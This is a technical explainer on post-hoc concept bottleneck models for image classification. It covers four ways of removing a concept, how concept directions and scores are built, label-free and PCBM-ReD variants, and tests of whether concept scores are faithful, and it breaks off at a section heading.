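# Post-hoc concept bottleneck models: removing a concept and measuring what changes

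## What a post-hoc concept bottleneck model is and what can be removed from it

A post-hoc concept bottleneck model is an image classifier that bases its decision on scores for concepts people can name, such as "dog" or "stripes". It is "post-hoc" because an engineer fits the concept layer on top of a network that is already trained, leaving that network unchanged. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) introduced the design, abbreviated PCBM. Each concept has its own score, so someone who suspects the classifier of relying on a concept it shouldn't can remove that score and observe the effect. But researchers use "remove" for at least four different operations, which change different parts of the model.

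### Backbone, embedding and final layer

An ordinary image classifier can be written as an encoder followed by a head (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026, *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*). The encoder, by far the larger part, turns the pixels of an image into a list of numbers. The head, often a single layer, turns that list into a class. An encoder that was trained earlier and is not trained further is usually called the backbone, written f. The list of numbers it produces for an image x is the image's embedding, f(x).

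The length of the embedding depends on the backbone. *A Patch is More Than a Token* (2026) gives lengths of 384, 768, 1,024 and 1,280 for four smaller members of DINOv3, a current family of image backbones. The largest member produces 4,096 numbers per image. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) describes a typical use of this largest model. The researchers froze the backbone, which has about seven billion parameters, and trained only a classifier of about 2.1 million parameters on its output. No later step changes a frozen backbone's weights, so the same image always yields the same embedding.

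The individual numbers in an embedding aren't labeled with concepts, and a single number may rise with fur, grass and a dozen other things at once. Interpretability research therefore relies on directions instead. According to the linear representation hypothesis, which Canizales and colleagues adopt, a network represents a concept such as "dog" as a direction in the space of embeddings, and one can measure how far an embedding points in that direction. An ordinary final layer doesn't use named concepts. It multiplies the raw embedding by a set of weights for each class and picks the class with the highest total, which is accurate but hard for a person to interpret.

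### The original concept bottleneck model

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) train a model to predict a fixed set of named concepts from an image, then predict the answer from those concepts alone. The concepts are called the "bottleneck" because all information must pass through them. Each training example consists of the image x, the labels c for every concept, and the target y. For instance, a model that grades arthritis from a knee x-ray first estimates the narrowing of the joint space and the presence of bone spurs, then computes the grade from these estimates. A radiologist can inspect the estimates and dispute them.

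On a dataset of 36,369 knee x-rays with 10 clinical concepts, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The best bottleneck models had an error of 0.418 on a grade running from 0 to 3, against 0.441 for a standard network. The bottleneck did reduce accuracy on the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The standard network misclassified 17.5% of the test images, a bottleneck model that learned concepts and species together misclassified 19.9%, and one that learned the concepts first and the species afterwards misclassified 24.3%.

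The larger problem is the need for concept labels. The bird dataset has about 1.3 million of them, 112 per photograph, and few real training sets include such labels. Koh and colleagues call this a drawback. Yuksekgonul and colleagues give it as their first reason for a new design and lost accuracy as their second. They add that nobody had shown how to edit a concept bottleneck model as a whole.

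### The post-hoc version

A post-hoc concept bottleneck model (CBM) keeps the backbone of an already trained network. *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso et al., 2024) describes three steps: remove the old classifier, add a layer that projects the backbone's embeddings onto concepts, and train a new classifier on the result. The training images don't need concept labels, because each concept direction comes either from a modest set of example images with and without the concept, possibly from another dataset, or from the concept's name, using a model such as CLIP that embeds text and images in one space. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk et al., 2026) uses "post-hoc CBM" for every model built this way and "PCBM" only for the version by Yuksekgonul et al.

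Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained classifiers to tell apart beaches, computers, motorcycles, stoves and tables. In one scenario, every training photograph of a table also contained a dog. One such photograph, x, is enough to show the chain.

The backbone turns it into the embedding f(x). The model holds a concept bank C, whose rows are the concept directions c_1, c_2 and so on, and computes for each concept i the score

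⟨f(x), c_i⟩ / ‖c_i‖²

that is, the inner product of the embedding with the concept direction, divided by the squared length of that direction. The scores together form the concept vector, f_C(x). The concept head g then computes a total for every class by multiplying each score by a weight, w, and adding a constant, b. A function called softmax converts the totals into probabilities. In training the head, the engineers penalise large weights, which drives many of them to zero and leaves a short list of concepts per class.

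In an example with invented numbers, the embedding is (3, 1, 2) and the bank has only two concepts, "dog" in the direction (1, 0, 1) and "wood" in the direction (0, 2, 0). The dog score is (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5 and the wood score is 2/4 = 0.5. If the class "table" has weights of 0.6 for dog and 1.0 for wood, its total is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.0. If "motorcycle" has weights of −0.2 and −0.4, its total is −0.7. A softmax over these two classes gives "table" a probability of about 0.94. The answer is right, but three quarters of the total for "table" comes from the dog score. An ordinary final layer could depend on dogs just as heavily, and nobody could tell from its weights.

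Koh and colleagues raised two objections to adding concepts after training. The first was accuracy. When they used linear probes, simple classifiers fitted to a standard network's internal activations, to recover the concepts, the average error per bird attribute was 0.09, against 0.03 for a model trained on the concepts. The second was that probes don't allow intervention, because even if a combination of neurons tracks bone spurs well, it is still unclear how to change the activations so that only that concept changes. The PCBM largely avoids the second objection because its head takes only the concept scores as input, so changing a score changes the input to the decision. The first objection still applies, because a backbone that never learned to represent bone spurs will not yield a good score for them.

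Adding the bottleneck post hoc still reduces accuracy. With eight concepts, the PCBM for skin lesions scored 0.947, close to the original network's 0.963, on a scale where 1 is perfect discrimination between benign and malignant. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 everyday classes, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0% with a bank of 170 concepts. On the birds, where a direct comparison was possible, an original concept bottleneck model on the same frozen backbone scored 62.9% and the PCBM 58.8%, though the original model needed about 20 times as many annotations to match the PCBM. These absolute figures are dated. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 96.0% on CIFAR-100 and 92.4% on the birds for a plain linear layer on frozen features. The loss of accuracy persists with newer backbones, and *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still describes it as a frequent result of the bottleneck.

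Yuksekgonul and colleagues propose a hybrid, PCBM-h, for cases where the concepts are not enough. It adds a residual predictor r that takes the embedding directly, so the output becomes g(f_C(x)) + r(f(x)). They fit r last, with the concept head fixed, to make up for what the concepts miss, and this brings accuracy on CIFAR-100 back to 68.0%. However, r also lets information bypass the bottleneck. Koh and colleagues had already warned that such a side channel prevents clean intervention on a single concept, because the channel may carry the same concept implicitly.

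### Correcting one image and editing the model

Koh and colleagues designed their model so that a person can intervene by correcting individual concept scores. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the x-ray can overwrite the bone-spur score, and the head then recomputes the grade. In a simulation that replaced predicted concepts with the true labels, correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

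Such a correction affects only the image in question. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call it local, in contrast to a global edit, which changes the model's weights and so its behaviour on every image. Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* that a local correction leaves the fault in the concept predictor, so the same error can recur with the next patient. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) extend this point to shortcuts that a model has learned from biased data.

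The example of the table with the dog shows why local correction cannot fix a shortcut. The dog score is correctly high because there is a dog in the picture. The error is in the weight that connects dogs with tables, which belongs to the head. "Dog" is a spurious concept here, meaning that it occurs with the class in the training data but doesn't define it. Removing its influence requires a global edit. Whether such edits improve a model has to be tested, and Midavaine and colleagues list global editing as the one main claim of the PCBM paper that they did not reproduce.

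### Four operations called removal

**Deletion** removes the concept's score from the concept vector for every class. After "dog" is deleted, the head computes the totals for both table and motorcycle from "wood" alone, and the weights on the remaining concepts don't change. With a linear head, removing the score is equivalent to setting it to zero, because a zero input adds nothing to any total. Lin and colleagues use this equivalence in their derivations. *CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) uses a head that also has weights for pairs of concepts. To delete a concept, it has to set the weight of every pair containing that concept to zero as well. It then rescales the remaining weights by a common factor.

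**Pruning**, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues define it, sets the weight of one concept to zero for one class. In their experiment, they pruned "dog" only for the class "table". The dog score stays in the concept vector, and the other four classes still use it. This is often more sensible than removing the concept for every class, because a concept that is spurious for tables may be needed to recognize kennels. They also tried scaling up the edited class's remaining weights so that their smaller total would not put the class at a disadvantage.

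**Refitting** trains the model again without the concept. Which parts are retrained depends on the architecture. For the original concept bottleneck model, Lin and colleagues define removal as training both the concept predictor and the label predictor on the remaining concepts, and they approximate the resulting model without running the full training. In a PCBM the concept directions are fixed beforehand, so only the head needs a new fit. Enouen and Galhotra freeze the backbone of their PCBMs and retrain the linear layer, but for a different architecture in the same study they fine-tune the entire network. Unlike deletion, refitting lets the other weights change, so a correlated concept can compensate for the missing one.

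**Erasure** alters the embedding from which the concept vector is computed. Canizales and colleagues define an erased embedding as one in which the chosen concept has zero strength and every other concept keeps its original strength, though they concede that practical procedures may disturb the other concepts too. *LEACE* (2023) instead requires that no linear classifier can detect the concept in the edited embedding. Neither approach retrains the backbone. Both edit its output before any other component uses it, so in a PCBM-h erasure also changes the input to the residual predictor, which deletion does not.

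| Operation | Concept vector f_C(x) | Concept head g | Embedding f(x) | Backbone weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | loses one score | remaining weights unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Pruning | unchanged | one weight set to zero, for one class | unchanged | unchanged |
| Refitting (PCBM) | loses one score | new weights for all remaining concepts | unchanged | unchanged |
| Erasure | changes, because the scores come from the embedding | unchanged unless someone refits it | changed | unchanged |

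Published papers use these terms less consistently than the table does. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) uses "pruning" to mean cutting a whole dimension out of a network, and "ablation" to mean keeping the dimension but letting no information through it. Both are closer to deletion than to what Yuksekgonul and colleagues call pruning. Readers who are told only that a concept "was removed" have to look up which numbers the researchers changed.

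"Representational change" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the embedding or to the concept vector. Deleting "dog" from a PCBM changes the concept vector of every image whose dog score was not already zero. It does not change any embedding, because the backbone is frozen and upstream of the edit, so comparing embeddings before and after deletion will show no difference even if the predictions shift drastically. The concept vector can also change without affecting the predictions, if the head gave the deleted concept a weight of zero for every class. Pruning can change a prediction from "table" to "stove" without changing the embedding or the concept vector.

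## Building the map from image features to named concepts

A concept can be removed only if the model has a score for it. The concept bank and the scoring rule therefore determine which concepts can be removed and how much of a removed concept remains in the other concepts' scores.

### From example images to a concept direction

For a concept such as "stripes", engineers collect images with and without stripes, run them through the frozen backbone and keep the embeddings. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used 50 positive and 50 negative images per concept. For everyday objects, they took 170 concepts from Broden, a collection of images with labels for objects ("dog"), settings ("snow"), textures ("stripes") and image qualities ("blurriness"). For skin lesions, they took eight concepts from Derm7pt, a dermatology dataset, including the blue-whitish veil and the pigment network. They used the task's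 own training images only for birds.

They then fit a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two groups of points with a flat boundary and keeps the boundary as far from both groups as it can. For embeddings z_n with labels t_n, which are +1 with the concept and −1 without it, an SVM minimises

½‖w‖² + κ Σ_n max(0, 1 − t_n(⟨w, z_n⟩ + b))

The first term favours a wide margin, because the distance from the boundary to the edge of the margin is 1/‖w‖. The second term penalises points that lie on the wrong side of the boundary or too near it, and κ sets the size of this penalty. The vector w is at right angles to the boundary, points to the side with the concept, and becomes the concept direction c_i. Been Kim and colleagues introduced this kind of vector in 2018 as the concept activation vector, or CAV. According to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*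 (2025), their software also fits a linear SVM by default.

Perfect separation of the 100 training images is weak evidence that the direction captures stripes. The CLIP image encoder used as the backbone for CIFAR-100 produces 1,024 numbers per image, and with that many dimensions a flat boundary can almost always separate 100 points, no matter how they are labeled. Testing the boundary on images that weren't used to fit it gives better evidence.

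Researchers also disagree about whether the SVM's vector is the right one. Suppose a concept raises the first number of an embedding, while changes in lighting add the same random amount to the first and the second. The best classifier cancels out the lighting by subtracting the second number from the first, so its direction is (1, −1), but the concept moves embeddings along (1, 0). *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes this sensitivity to noise and an alternative by Pahde and colleagues, the pattern concept activation vector, which estimates how the embedding changes with the label. With yes-or-no labels, this means subtracting the mean embedding of the negative images from that of the positive ones. *ConEx* (2026), a method for drawing concept-based heat maps, uses the same difference of means because it withstands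 perturbations better than an SVM. In the experiments of *FastCAV* (2025), a faster estimator gave directions similar to the SVM's. The faster estimator's directions varied less from one set of negative images to the next, partly because the SVM software relearns its boundary each time with a randomised optimiser. The choice of estimator may therefore make little difference for scoring images. It matters more for later erasing the direction from the embedding, since erasing (1, −1) would leave part of the concept in place.

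A poor choice of images can do more damage. In the training photographs from the previous section, every table came with a dog. If an engineer took the positives for "dog" from those photographs and the negatives from the other four classes, the SVM would learn a mixture of dog and table. The reproducibility study therefore advises taking both positives and negatives from the same class when the concept is a suspected shortcut. Yuksekgonul and colleagues avoided the problem by taking "dog" from Broden, where dogs don't usually appear with tables, but Broden's dogs may look different from those in the task.

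### From directions to scores

Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the scores, ⟨f(x), c_i⟩ / ‖c_i‖² for concept i, as the projection of the embedding onto the space that the concept directions span. But the scores are the coordinates of that projection only if the directions are all at right angles to each other, which is rare in practice. Engineers fit each direction separately, so concepts that occur together in the example images tend to get similar directions, as *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) points out.

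The earlier example, with "dog" and "wood", used directions at right angles. Keep the embedding (3, 1, 2) and the dog direction (1, 0, 1), but replace "wood" with "fur" in the direction (1, 1, 0). The formula gives a dog score of 5/2 = 2.5 and a fur score of 4/2 = 2. But the embedding is exactly two parts dog and one part fur, because 2·(1, 0, 1) + 1·(1, 1, 0) = (3, 1, 2). To obtain these coordinates, 2 and 1, one has to solve for all the concepts together:

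a = (CCᵀ)⁻¹ C f(x)

where C is the concept bank. The PCBM formula treats each concept alone, so its score s_i contains a share of every concept that overlaps with it:

s_i = a_i + Σ_{j≠i} a_j ⟨c_i, c_j⟩ / ‖c_i‖²

For fur, this is 1 + 2·½ = 2. If no direction is a combination of the others, a linear head without a penalty on its weights can reach the same predictions from either set of numbers. But after someone deletes "dog", the fur score is still 2, and half of it comes from the dog part of the embedding.

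Two smaller properties of the formula also affect removal. The formula omits the SVM's constant b, so a score of zero means that the embedding is at right angles to the concept's direction, not that it lies on the boundary between stripes and no stripes. An SVM's vector is also longer when the margin is narrower, so dividing by its squared length shrinks the scores of concepts that are hard to separate. The head then needs larger weights to use those concepts, and training penalises large weights.

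### Concept directions from text

For many concepts nobody has 50 labelled pairs. If the backbone is the image encoder of CLIP, a name is enough, because CLIP's developers trained an image encoder and a text encoder together so that a picture and its caption land close to each other. Yuksekgonul and colleagues simply take the text embedding as the concept direction:

c_stripes = f_text("stripes")

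The concept names come from ConceptNet, an open database of relations between everyday terms. The concepts for each class are all the terms linked to it by one of five relations: hasA, isA, partOf, HasProperty and MadeOf. "Cat" yields whiskers and sharp claws, "truck" yields bumper and roof, and "dog" yields the broader categories animal and canine. This gives 206 concepts for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 527 for CIFAR-100.

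On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 52.0% with the labelled Broden concepts to 60.0% with the CLIP concepts. Some or all of this gain may come from the size of the CLIP bank rather than its text directions. The CLIP bank is three times as large, and Schmalwasser and colleagues show that accuracy rises with the number of directions even when the directions are random.

Text directions also have weaknesses. CLIP represents "red" and "thorns" well, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues found it less reliable for specialised terms such as "blue-whitish veil". The text and image embeddings also occupy two separate cones in the shared space. Canizales and colleagues therefore subtract the average text embedding from each concept embedding and the average image embedding from each image embedding, then rescale both. Without the first subtraction, the concept directions share a large component, which raises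 or lowers all of an image's concept scores together.

### Training the concept head

With the concept bank fixed, the engineers train the head on the labelled images of the task. Yuksekgonul and colleagues minimise

E[L(g(f_C(x)), y)] + (λ / (N_c K)) · Ω(g)

over the weights w and constants b of the linear head g. Here E is the average over the training images and L is the classification loss, usually cross-entropy, which is small when the model gives the correct class y a high probability. N_c is the number of concepts, K the number of classes, and λ the strength of the penalty Ω. The penalty is an elastic net, a blend of two ways of measuring the size of the weights:

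Ω(g) = α‖w‖₁ + (1 − α)‖w‖₂²

The first term sums the absolute values of the weights, and the second sums their squares. All the experiments use α = 0.99. At that value, a weight of 0.1 has a gradient of 0.99 from the first term and only 0.002 from the second, before scaling by λ/(N_c K). The first term's gradient stays the same size as the weight shrinks, so it drives many weights to exactly zero. The second term alone would leave them small but nonzero.

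The resulting short lists of concepts often make sense. For malignant lesions, the largest weights fell on blue-whitish veils, atypical pigment networks and irregular streaks, which dermatologists also associate with melanoma. With eight concepts, the PCBM came close to the original network's accuracy on this task. Midavaine and colleagues repeated the experiments and broadly confirmed the PCBM's accuracy results.

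A weight of zero doesn't prove that a concept is irrelevant. If two concepts have nearly identical scores, the absolute-value term is almost the same whether the head splits the weight between them or puts it all on one. An engineer who deletes "dog" and refits the head may then find a large weight on "fur", which had none before. Yuksekgonul and colleagues caution that the weights may not reflect a concept's causal effect.

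### Adding the residual predictor

For PCBM-h, the engineers freeze both the concept bank and the head and solve a second problem:

min over r of E[L(g(f_C(x)) + r(f(x)), y)]

The residual predictor, r(f(x)) = w_rᵀ f(x) + b_r, is also linear. Yuksekgonul and colleagues train it for ten epochs with a mild penalty on the squared weights.

The order matters because both parts are linear in the embedding. The concept scores are linear functions of f(x) and the head is linear in the scores, so for each class k the whole PCBM-h weights the embedding by

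Σ_i w_{k,i} c_i / ‖c_i‖² + w_{r,k}

which is an ordinary linear classifier in two pieces. It is no surprise that its accuracy comes close to that of the original final layer. If the engineers fitted both pieces together, r could take over most of the work and leave little for the concepts to explain. Fitting the concept head first forces it to do as much as it can. It also guarantees that a PCBM and its PCBM-h have identical concept weights, and that dropping r restores the PCBM exactly. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest reading the gap in accuracy between the two as a measure of how much the concept bank lacks.

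On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the residual predictor changed predictions mostly where the PCBM was unsure and probably wrong. That is reassuring for ordinary test images, but the residual predictor can still use information about a concept that has been removed from the bottleneck, so edits to a PCBM-h tend to have less effect than edits to a PCBM.

### Label-free concept bottleneck models

Later designs mostly keep this chain but change where the directions come from. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) describes a family of concept bottleneck models with one template, a matrix of concept directions followed by a linear classifier. In the PCBM, the matrix comes from a ready-made bank. In other models in the family, it comes from a language model or from patterns in the embeddings. The template is useful but leaves out some detail,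 as two of these designs show.

The text version of the PCBM works only if the backbone is CLIP's own image encoder. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) remove this restriction by using CLIP as a labeller. They first collect concept names by asking the language model GPT-3 for each class's most important recognisable features, the things most commonly seen around it, and its superclasses. Filters then delete names longer than 30 characters, names too similar to a class or to another concept, and names that CLIP does not match strongly to any training image. In one run for CIFAR-10, these filters kept 147 of 177 names.

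Next, they compute a CLIP score for every pair of training image and concept name, and train a matrix W_c that turns the backbone's embedding into concept scores, f_c(x) = W_c f(x). For each concept, the training compares two lists with one entry per image, the model's scores q and CLIP's scores P. It standardises both lists to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, cubes every entry and maximises the cosine similarity of the results:

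sim = ⟨q̄³, P̄³⟩ / (‖q̄³‖ ‖P̄³‖)

Cubing turns a standardised score of 2 into 8 and a score of 0.5 into 0.125, so the match depends mainly on the images that show the concept most strongly. The method then drops concepts whose similarity on validation images is below 0.45. In the CIFAR-10 run, it dropped "a bed", "a coffee mug", "a crew", "a house" and "a wheel", which left 142 concepts. The final layer is a sparse head with an elastic-net penalty, and the researchers set the penalty strength λ so that each class has 25 to 35 nonzero weights.

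The method scaled to ImageNet, with a thousand classes and 4,505 concepts, where it reached 71.95% accuracy, compared with 76.13% for the standard network. On CIFAR-100 it reached 65.1% with 824 concepts. Part of the remaining gap comes from the sparsity constraint. Without it, the CIFAR-100 model reached 67.9%, but the explanations became practically unreadable because the ten largest contributions accounted for almost none of a decision. The source of concept names mattered little on most datasets, except for the bird dataset, where accuracy fell from 74.3% with GPT-3 to 2.2% with ConceptNet, which has no useful information on species such as the groove-billed ani. For medical images, Oikarinen and colleagues still recommend methods that use labelled concepts.

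Oikarinen and colleagues standardise each concept score over the training images before the head uses it. Deleting a concept by setting its score to zero therefore treats the image as having an average amount of the concept, whereas in a PCBM it treats the image as if its embedding were at right angles to the concept direction.

### PCBM-ReD

The label-free method selects concept names without regard to what the backbone represents. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) starts from the embeddings instead. Its method, PCBM-ReD ("ReD" stands for "representation decomposition"), has five steps.

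1. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each embedding from a few entries of a large learned dictionary of directions.
2. For every dictionary entry they take the 20 images that activate it most. A vision-language model describes these images, and a language model condenses the descriptions into candidate names such as "white bellies".
3. The language model rates each name from 1 to 10 for the task, with instructions to favour visible, discriminating features and avoid shortcuts such as backgrounds. Only names that score above 6 remain.
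4. A greedy algorithm builds the bank from the CLIP text embeddings of these names. At each step it adds the name that most reduces the error in reconstructing a sample of image embeddings, and it rejects any name whose embedding is an exact combination of those already chosen.
5. Orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard algorithm that picks directions one at a time and refits all the coefficients after each pick, writes each image embedding as a weighted sum of concept directions plus a remainder:

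f(x) = Σ_j a_j c_j + ε

The model discards the remainder ε, and a linear layer W classifies the reconstructed embedding Σ_j a_j c_j. The autoencoder's own directions are used only to find candidate concept names, and the final model uses directions derived from those names.

The coefficients a_j are the concept scores. Unlike the PCBM's scores, they are fitted jointly, like the 2 and 1 in the example of dog and fur. An earlier method, SpLiCE, also rebuilds CLIP embeddings from named concepts, but it allows only nonnegative coefficients, as *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) explains. PCBM-ReD also allows negative coefficients, so an image can have a negative score for a concept.

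With a large CLIP backbone, PCBM-ReD averaged 86.97% over 11 datasets, against 87.38% for a linear classifier on the same encoder. It scored slightly higher than the classifier on ImageNet and the bird dataset, but the two use features from different points in the encoder, so the comparison is not quite even. It trailed the classifier most on skin lesions, at 81.39% against 83.18%, and Gong and colleagues suggest that general-purpose models lack the vocabulary to describe lesions. The CIFAR-100 figures below all use the smaller CLIP backbone from the original PCBM experiments.

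| Model | Source of the concept directions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no concepts | – | 70.1% |
| PCBM | SVMs on labelled images, 170 concepts | 52.0% |
| PCBM with CLIP concepts | text embeddings of ConceptNet terms, 527 concepts | 60.0% |
| PCBM-h with labelled concepts | as for the PCBM, plus a residual predictor | 68.0% |
| Label-free CBM | matrix trained to match CLIP scores, 824 concepts | 65.1% |
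| PCBM-ReD | text embeddings of names found through the features | 70.0% |

Both later papers report only 56.0% for the PCBM with CLIP concepts. That figure comes from the first version of the PCBM paper, so they somewhat overstate their lead over the PCBM.

PCBM-ReD closes the gap almost completely without a residual predictor, but its representations are only relatively sparse. Gong and colleagues tune the number of nonzero coefficients for each image, and the search starts at 650. The joint embedding of their large backbone has 768 dimensions, so a bank can contain at most 768 linearly independent directions, and 650 of them can reproduce nearly everything in an embedding. A test with no trained final layer supports this. When the researchers classified images by comparing them directly with text embeddings of the class names, the reconstructions scored 69.73% on average and the original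 embeddings 69.69%. High accuracy with so many coefficients is therefore weak evidence that the named concepts explain the decisions. Results with smaller banks are more informative, and Gong and colleagues report that accuracy nearly levels off at 300 concepts and is still reasonable at 50.

With the joint fit, an engineer has to choose how to remove a concept, a choice that doesn't arise in a PCBM. In the example, deleting the dog coefficient after the fit leaves a fur coefficient of 1. If the engineer instead takes "dog" out of the bank and decomposes the embedding again, the fur coefficient rises to 2, because fur now accounts for part of what dog explained. Pruning a concept from a single class is also harder. The weight of concept j for class k is the inner product of c_j with the k-th column of W, so changing that column to make one weight zero also changes the weights of overlapping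 concepts. An engineer can avoid this by writing out the table of class and concept weights and editing one entry, but then the model no longer classifies by a single linear layer on the reconstructed embedding.

### Choices that limit later removal

Whether the concept bank includes a given shortcut depends on where the concepts come from. Oikarinen and colleagues ask GPT-3 for things commonly seen around each class, which adds context to the bank, including many likely shortcuts. Gong and colleagues screen these out. In their illustration for bird species, "white bellies" is rated 8 and "aquatic environment" 3, so the second never gets a score. Screening improves the explanations, but if the classifier relies on water, there is no water concept to delete, and a nearly complete reconstruction can still carry that information through other concepts. An engineer who plans to look for shortcuts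 should add the suspected ones to the bank by hand, regardless of their automatic rating.

Automatic concept sources also vary from run to run. When Oikarinen and colleagues generated their ImageNet concepts a second time, they got 4,380 instead of 4,523. Accuracy barely changed, from 71.95% to 71.89%, but the concepts and weights behind individual decisions could differ considerably. Two models with similar accuracy may therefore have different concepts available to remove.

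A larger concept bank usually raises accuracy but makes a clean deletion harder. In a label-free CIFAR-10 model built without filters, the three largest weights for "automobile" belonged to "cars", "car" and "a car", so deleting one would have left the other two. Filtering removed such duplicates and lowered accuracy only slightly, from 86.6% to 86.3%. PCBM-ReD instead requires concepts to be linearly independent, which is a weaker safeguard because it excludes only concepts that are exact linear combinations of others. Its skin-lesion bank, for example, contains both "brown dots and globules" and "darker brown dots and globules".

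A concept bank with more concepts than there are image features must contain redundant scores. The label-free ImageNet model computes 4,505 concept scores from 2,048 features, so at least 2,457 of the scores are exact linear combinations of the rest. Deleting one of those changes the existing head's predictions if the head gives it weight, but removes no information, because a refitted head could recover the deleted score from the others. A bank of eight concepts is easy to inspect, but each deletion may remove a large part of the information the model uses for the task.

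The residual predictor is the easiest of the three choices to reverse, since an engineer can fit it for accuracy and drop it before testing a deletion. The test then measures the behaviour of the PCBM, which on CIFAR-100 is 16 percentage points less accurate than the PCBM-h that people would use.

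## Checking that a concept score means what its name says

Deleting the "dog" score tests a model's reliance on dogs only if the score tracks dogs. Suppose an engineer deletes it and accuracy on tables doesn't change. The model may never have relied on dogs, or the score may have responded to carpets while other scores carried the information about dogs. A large drop in accuracy is also ambiguous, because a score that responds to living rooms would help the model recognise tables. The deletion alone can't distinguish these cases, so the engineer has to check the score first.

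Schmalwasser and colleagues call a set of concept directions faithful if it minimises

E[L(π(f(x)), c)]

where π turns an embedding into concept scores, c holds the true concept labels, L measures the mismatch, and the average runs over images from the task. An ideal dog score would equal the probability that the image contains a dog. Since the definition refers to the task's own images, a direction that finds every dog in Broden can still be unfaithful. The class doesn't appear in the definition at all, so a model can classify perfectly with unfaithful scores. Conversely, a faithful score can still carry extra information that the head exploits.

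### Why random directions classify well

Papers on post-hoc models usually offer classification accuracy as the main evidence that the concepts work. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, note that random concepts can reach an accuracy comparable to that of the leading models. Schmalwasser and colleagues examined this case by filling a concept bank with random numbers from a normal distribution, scaling every direction to length 1, and training only the usual sparse linear head. On CIFAR-100, accuracy approached that of the model without a bottleneck as they added directions. Models with real concepts did only marginally better than models with the same number of random directions, and the pattern was similar on CIFAR-10 and the bird dataset.

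Random scores work because, together, they can hold all the information in the embedding. Suppose that in every embedding, as in the earlier example (3, 1, 2), the first number is the sum of the other two. Each embedding then has the form (s + t, s, t). For the example, the inner products with two arbitrary directions, (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, −1), are 3s + t = 5 and s − t = −1. Solving these equations gives s = 1 and t = 2, which determine the whole embedding. Neither score means anything, but a head that receives both can compute whatever the original final layer computed.

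Schmalwasser and colleagues prove the general case under three assumptions:

1. The embeddings lie in a flat subspace with m dimensions, so that f(x) = Uz, where the columns of U span the subspace and z has m entries.
2. The original classifier is linear before its softmax, with weights W.
3. The scores are c = σ(P f(x)), where P is a random matrix with K ≥ m rows and σ is a function that can be inverted.

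The matrix PU then has full column rank with probability 1, so its pseudoinverse (PU)† recovers z, and the head

h(c) = softmax(W U (PU)† σ⁻¹(c))

reproduces the original predictions exactly. A PCBM applies no σ, so in its case this head is a single linear layer, the same kind that a PCBM trains. The proof shows only that such a head exists. Training may find a different one, and a strong sparsity penalty makes this one harder to reach because it usually needs many nonzero weights.

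Real embeddings don't lie exactly in a flat subspace. For curved surfaces, Schmalwasser and colleagues rely on a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about how well random projections preserve distances. It requires a number of random directions that grows in proportion to the surface's dimension m, but only with the logarithm of the number of entries in the embedding. A sufficiently flexible head could then recover the embedding from far fewer scores than the embedding has entries. The experiments support this account, since a linear decoder trained to rebuild the embeddings from the random scores had steadily lower error as the researchers added directions.

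The earlier doubt about PCBM-ReD's 650 coefficients therefore applies to any bank of several hundred concepts. Even with eight concepts, high accuracy shows only that the scores together contain information relevant to the task, not that each score measures the concept it is named after.

### Concept images that differ from the task images

The first cause of unfaithful scores is learning concept directions from a separate image collection, such as Broden. "Striped" may mean the same thing in both collections, but striped fabric and striped birds can lie in different parts of the embedding space, so a boundary that separates striped from unstriped fabric may not work for birds. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the images change but the relation between an image and its correct label stays the same.

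Schmalwasser and colleagues adapt a bound by Ben-David and colleagues from the theory of transferring classifiers between datasets:

J_task ≤ J_aux + ½ d + Ω + λ

J_task is the average concept error on the task images, and J_aux is the error on the concept images. The divergence d measures how much the two collections differ in ways the available classifiers can detect. Ω accounts for the limited number of samples, and λ is the lowest combined error that a single direction can achieve on both collections.

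To estimate d, they train a linear classifier to tell the two collections apart by their embeddings. If its error on held-out images is ε, the estimate is

d ≈ 2(1 − 2ε)

A classifier that can only guess (ε = 0.5) gives d = 0, and one that never errs (ε = 0) gives d = 2. The calculation is practical because it needs no concept labels for the task images.

The bound is often too loose to be a useful guarantee. A classifier with 10% error gives d = 1.6, which adds 0.8 to an error that can't exceed 1 for yes-or-no predictions. The estimate is more useful for comparing sources of concept images. On Elements, a synthetic dataset described below, it correlated above 0.9 with the actual change in concept error between collections. In a test with birds and Broden, the researchers matched concepts such as "bill" and "beak" and found a correlation above 0.85, but the test covered only two collections.

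They also treat λ as negligible because a concept's definition doesn't change between collections. But even with a shared definition, one linear direction in a frozen embedding may not be able to express the concept in both collections. If the backbone represents striped fabric and striped feathers in unrelated ways, λ may be large. The divergence can also be high for reasons that have nothing to do with the concept, such as a white background in one collection.

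### Labelling errors that follow the features

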